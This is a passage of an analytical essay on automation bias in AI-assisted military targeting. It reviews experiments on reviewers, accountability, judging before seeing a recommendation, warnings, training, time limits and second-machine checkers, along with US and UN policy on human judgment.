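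The scale of recent campaigns makes this concern realistic. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine could now produce 100 in a day. In Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. War on the Rocks cites Project Maven's claim that it could raise the pace to 5,000 in a day.

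This danger would remain even with a perfect targeting system. Suppose every target is a fighter and each strike kills one bystander, which a commander judges proportionate. An army that strikes 10,000 targets instead of 100 would kill 10,000 bystanders instead of 100, without making any targeting errors.

Shany and Shereshevsky discuss tightening the rule on proportionality. One option would presume a strike illegal if software helped to select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that strict limits could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A limit that applied only to software-assisted strikes would also require a definition of assistance, since software now handles some of the data behind most targets.

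He also accepts that nobody knows whether armies would cause much less destruction without the software. In a war with deep hostility on both sides, commanders might order as many strikes as their staff could manage by hand. The pace of the Iran campaign is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because target lists also grow when a government has broader aims or more weapons. Still, no measure of targeting errors would detect the harm he describes.

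### Why the reports do not give an error rate for teams

Dividing the known errors by the number of strikes does not give a reliable error rate. One school among about 1,000 targets on the first day would be a rate of 0.1 percent, and one among 13,000 would be less than 0.01 percent. But the school became known because more than 100 children died there and reporters investigated. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse after an equally careless check might never come to public attention. Even the number of publicly alleged errors is in dispute. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States unlawfully struck a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd on the day the school was hit, but Central Command denies carrying out that attack.

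The number of strikes is also the wrong denominator. Analysts may have chosen some of the 13,000 targets without a recommendation from Maven, and the total leaves out every recommendation that a person rejected. As with the Patriot shootdowns, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers caught is therefore unknown. People sometimes catch such mistakes, as they did with the Chinese ship, but the public knows about that case only because someone told CNN.

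For Lavender, by contrast, there is a reported error rate for the machine but none for the targets that officers approved. No one has published what analysts in either war would have chosen without the software, or what the software would have chosen without them, so we cannot tell from the reports whether the teams did better or worse than either would have alone. The reports also contain no count of misses. The Pentagon inquiry will not fill these gaps even if it is published in full, because it concerns a single target that investigators examined after the strike had gone wrong.

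## Changes to the team that lower or raise error

A force that uses targeting software can decide how many people check the software's output, what they see and when, how they train, and how long they have for each check. Experimenters have tested several of these choices one at a time, mostly on people doing flight or medical tasks. Adding a second person did not measurably reduce automation bias. Teaching people about the bias reduced it, but they still followed more than 40% of the machine's wrong instructions.

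### A second person

People tend to work less hard when they share a task, so having a second person watch the same display may not reduce errors, even though each could notice what the other overlooks. Skitka's report to NASA cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which three-person groups watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

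Skitka and her colleagues tested crew size on the flight simulator from their earlier experiment, with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs and individuals were equally likely to make either kind of error, according to the published paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

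The crews' results varied enough that a difference of less than about 0.7 errors in six events would probably not have been statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But two independent observers should have produced a much larger one. If each misses 31 percent of events, both will miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, which would have cut the average from 1.85 missed events to about 0.6. The experiment would almost certainly have detected that drop.

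A parallel NASA study put professional pilots in two-person crews and found that automation bias persisted. It did not test pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

The co-pilots in Skitka's experiment were busy, so a second analyst with nothing else to do might catch more errors. But an analyst who sees the machine's label and a colleague's approval before looking at the video will probably add little. Showing the second analyst only the video should make the two analysts' errors more independent, although the experiment did not test this. Requiring both analysts to approve would increase misses.

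### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision may check it more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-related errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

When Mosier and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable, however, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did do better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also feel accountable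 already, in which case an experimenter's instruction would add little. The same could be true of trained analysts.

In a simulated combat identification task, 52 students searched a display with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time, according to the abstract of *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. This suggests that accountable students depended less on a poor aid. The experiment was small, with perhaps 13 students in each condition, and the abstract does not separate false positives from misses.

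Accountability can change an operator's threshold for approving targets. Officers who have to explain every civilian death but no escaped fighter have a reason to reject doubtful targets, including valid ones, while officers whose commanders count approved targets have a reason to approve them. Holding officers accountable for accuracy would avoid both problems, but someone would have to establish afterwards what each target was. Naming a responsible person is much easier but may achieve little. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that someone can remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine's output.

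### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst who sees the machine's answer first may look only for evidence that supports it. Designers can prevent this by hiding the answer until the analyst has recorded their own judgement. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing design, meaning one that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on a machine's advice, using a nutrition task with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Operators who dislike these designs may work around them, for example by entering any answer to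 make the advice appear.

Having people make their own judgement before they see the machine's advice should help with weak automation bias, because it makes them look at the evidence, but it protects less against the strong form. Participants in the recent aircraft and robot experiments all answered before they received advice, and they still gave up between about 10 and 70 percent of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so people might have done worse without the first judgement.

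Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. This may explain why, in the clinical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled, teams gained more when clinicians saw the AI's output from the start.

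The best order therefore depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose that judging first makes analysts reject an extra 20 percent of the machine's wrong recommendations and an extra 5 percent of its right ones. If the machine is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, judging first prevents 6 errors and adds 3.5. If it is wrong in only 10, judging first prevents 2 errors and adds 4.5. Even in the second case, a commander who thinks a false positive is much worse than a miss might still want analysts to judge first when the machine recommends a strike.

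Analysts could also record a first judgement on only a random tenth of cases. That would still show how often they and the software make the same mistakes, without slowing down the rest.

### Explanations

An explanation of a machine's recommendation can help an analyst find a flaw in it, but it can also increase misplaced trust. The second effect seems most common among users who are inexperienced or never learn whether the advice was right.

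Explanations probably also help more when the user can check them. If software shows that it labelled a building a barracks because of a ten-year-old database entry, an analyst can look for newer information. Highlighting only the roof and outer wall doesn't help an analyst spot a mistake unless they already know what a barracks looks like.

Users' own reports are an unreliable test of whether an explanation changed their behaviour. In a study published by the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that people said they relied more on an AI's advice when it was more explainable, but their actual reliance did not increase. Hood suggests that letting people choose how much explanation they receive may improve joint accuracy more than giving them more of it.

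### Warnings and displayed confidence

The simplest change is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments on a made-up medical task. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each image and got 10 of 60 wrong, all with the same mix of colours. The table gives the share of those 10 images that participants got wrong.

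| Experiment | What participants learned about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 adults online) | It can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | No warning | about 30% |
| 3 (243 adults online) | It can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
| | Warned, but worked without the AI | 4% |

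Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than students who heard nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the task with the AI.

The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, but the benefit almost disappeared, and the remaining difference (32 versus 35 percent) was not significant. Differences between samples may explain the change, or the second experiment may have overestimated the effect. Either way, a force should not expect a notice on the login screen to reduce errors much.

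The third experiment also shows that an aid can increase errors when people are already good at a task. Across all 60 images, unaided participants made about 2 errors, participants with the AI made about 4, and the AI alone made 10. Participants with the AI caught about two thirds of its mistakes. On this task, removing the AI would have reduced errors far more than any warning.

Some of the AI's influence lasted after the experimenters switched it off. On new images with the mix of colours that the AI had mislabelled, people who had used it without a warning were wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who had received the warning and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute credit the warning with reducing this lasting bias, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant. The evidence that the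 AI itself had a lasting effect is stronger. Because of this effect, testing analysts who have worked with targeting software for months may no longer accurately measure how people perform alone.

A general warning also doesn't help people choose which recommendations to doubt. In Skitka's crew experiment, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, whether the instruction was right or wrong, and the prompt made no difference to their errors.

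Information about the particular case should be more useful. Displays of reliability helped users in the Canadian combat identification experiments, but across the pooled studies, displaying an AI's confidence had no significant average benefit. Such a display can help only if the confidence shown is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong. A machine trained on an outdated database may label a school as a barracks with complete confidence.

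### Training

Teaching people about automation bias seems to reduce different errors than experience of a machine's failures does. In Skitka's crew experiment, students given the usual instructions, which said they could verify the aid's directives, followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students told that they must verify every directive followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group was also told to verify every directive, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group. The lesson made no difference to how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

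For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses watched the process more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as the others did and made as many commission errors.

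The trainees in that experiment had seen the system fail to raise an alarm, but they had not seen it give a wrong diagnosis. They seem to have learned only to distrust the absence of an alarm. Practice at finding vehicles that the software missed may therefore not help an analyst notice a bus that it has labelled a missile launcher. Training would probably need to include both kinds of failure and reveal the correct answer each time. It should also include cases in which the machine was right and the analyst wrong, because people who see only an algorithm's mistakes may start to reject good advice.

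In the earlier hypothetical unit, the reviewer approved 70 percent of the machine's flags unchecked, and the team approved about 66 false targets. If training cut unchecked approvals by a third, as it cut commission errors in Skitka's experiment, the number of false targets approved would fall to about 47. The number of real targets approved would also fall, from about 85 to 80. The gain would be worthwhile, but 47 is still about five times the 9 false targets the unit would approve if the reviewer checked every flag.

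The experiment also does not show how long the benefit would last, because Skitka's students took their test immediately after the lesson. An analyst might attend a course months before a war and then spend weeks using software that is nearly always right.

### Time

Checking a machine's answer takes time, so a shorter deadline should lead people to rely more on the machine. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and found that people given more time were less anchored to an AI's prediction. In a second experiment, giving people extra time and an explanation when the AI had low confidence improved their decisions on cases where the AI was unsure and wrong.

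An armed force could divide its analysts' time in the same way, giving more to doubtful targets and less to obvious ones. But a wrong recommendation made with high confidence would then receive the least attention. To guard against this, analysts could also fully examine a random sample of the high-confidence recommendations.

A deadline probably does more harm when people have other work, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Giving an analyst two minutes per target and no other duties may be safer than giving the same analyst five minutes while they also answer messages and watch a second screen.

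The rule for targets that nobody has had time to check may matter more than the deadline. Suppose the machine flags 90 real targets and 90 false ones, and a proper check takes ten minutes. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer can check 48 of them. If the unit approves the other 132 unchecked, it will approve about 68 false targets in all. If it holds them back, it will approve 2 or 3 false targets, but only about 19 real ones.

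Waiting to check a target does little harm if it is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but could get a crew killed if it is an approaching missile. A single rule for both would be too slow for air defence or too permissive for planned strikes.

### A second machine as checker

Software can check every recommendation without getting tired, which makes it appealing when analysts are scarce. It reduces errors only if it catches the first machine's mistakes, so its value depends on whether it uses different sources, as with the checks introduced after the Minab strike.

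Buying the checker from another company may not make it independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. These were text questions, and image detectors may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that errors could overlap more as models improve, even though each model makes fewer.

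A redundant checker can also do harm, because people treat agreement as evidence. Participants in the drone experiments did this with the robot's random opinions. An analyst who sees that two programs approved a target may check it less carefully than if only one had, even when both programs read the same database entry.

A checker that uses separate evidence can save analysts a lot of time. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 that are wrong. The checker flags 9 of those and also raises false alerts on 5 percent of the rest, about 59 alerts in total. If each review takes half an hour, analysts need about 30 hours to resolve the alerts, compared with 500 hours to examine the whole list. They would miss one wrong target that a perfect full review would have caught.

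About five in six of those alerts would be false, so analysts in a hurry might start to dismiss them, as personnel reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before Minab. The software could prevent this by blocking a strike until somebody records the evidence that resolved the alert. A force could test the checker by secretly adding outdated entries to an exercise database, then counting how many the checker flags and how many of those the analysts remove.

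### What governments require

The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, trained operators and displays that those operators can readily understand. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to revise the directive. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the situation. That flexibility is reasonable, but it means a tester cannot use the phrase to decide whether an operator is checking enough.

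The directive's definitions leave two further gaps. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that an operator has approved. If the formation scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether they may search for the individual tanks. If they did, nobody would have checked the vehicles they selected, because the operator checked the formation. It is also unclear how the directive covers AI that plans and recommends actions without being part of a weapon. Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns such advice.

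The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, calls for training personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that this training should cover the bias itself, since a direct order to verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help.

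In its draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons asks states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". A separate paragraph covers unintended bias, including bias in data sets. The group also asks for realistic simulations of how a system will be used, and for training and instructions for operators and those in the chain of command.

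The draft does not specify which measures would reduce automation bias. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the paragraph but urged states to discuss where the risk arises and what could prevent it. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the references to "preventing and mitigating bias" in the chair's revised text. A state could comply with such wording by adding a "Verify" label to every recommendation, though this label had no effect in Skitka's experiment.

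Experiments on combat identification give some support for displays that show how reliable an aid is. They also give some support for accountability, but only in the small student study. The evidence for lessons on automation bias and for practice with a system's failures comes from simulated flights and industrial processes. Nobody in those experiments had to decide whether to kill, so the benefit for lethal decisions is untested. Realistic simulations, which both the directive and the UN draft call for, would be a good way to test it. A force could randomly assign units to different training and slip recommendations it knows are wrong into the exercise. It could then count how many civilians each unit approved as targets and how many real targets it rejected.
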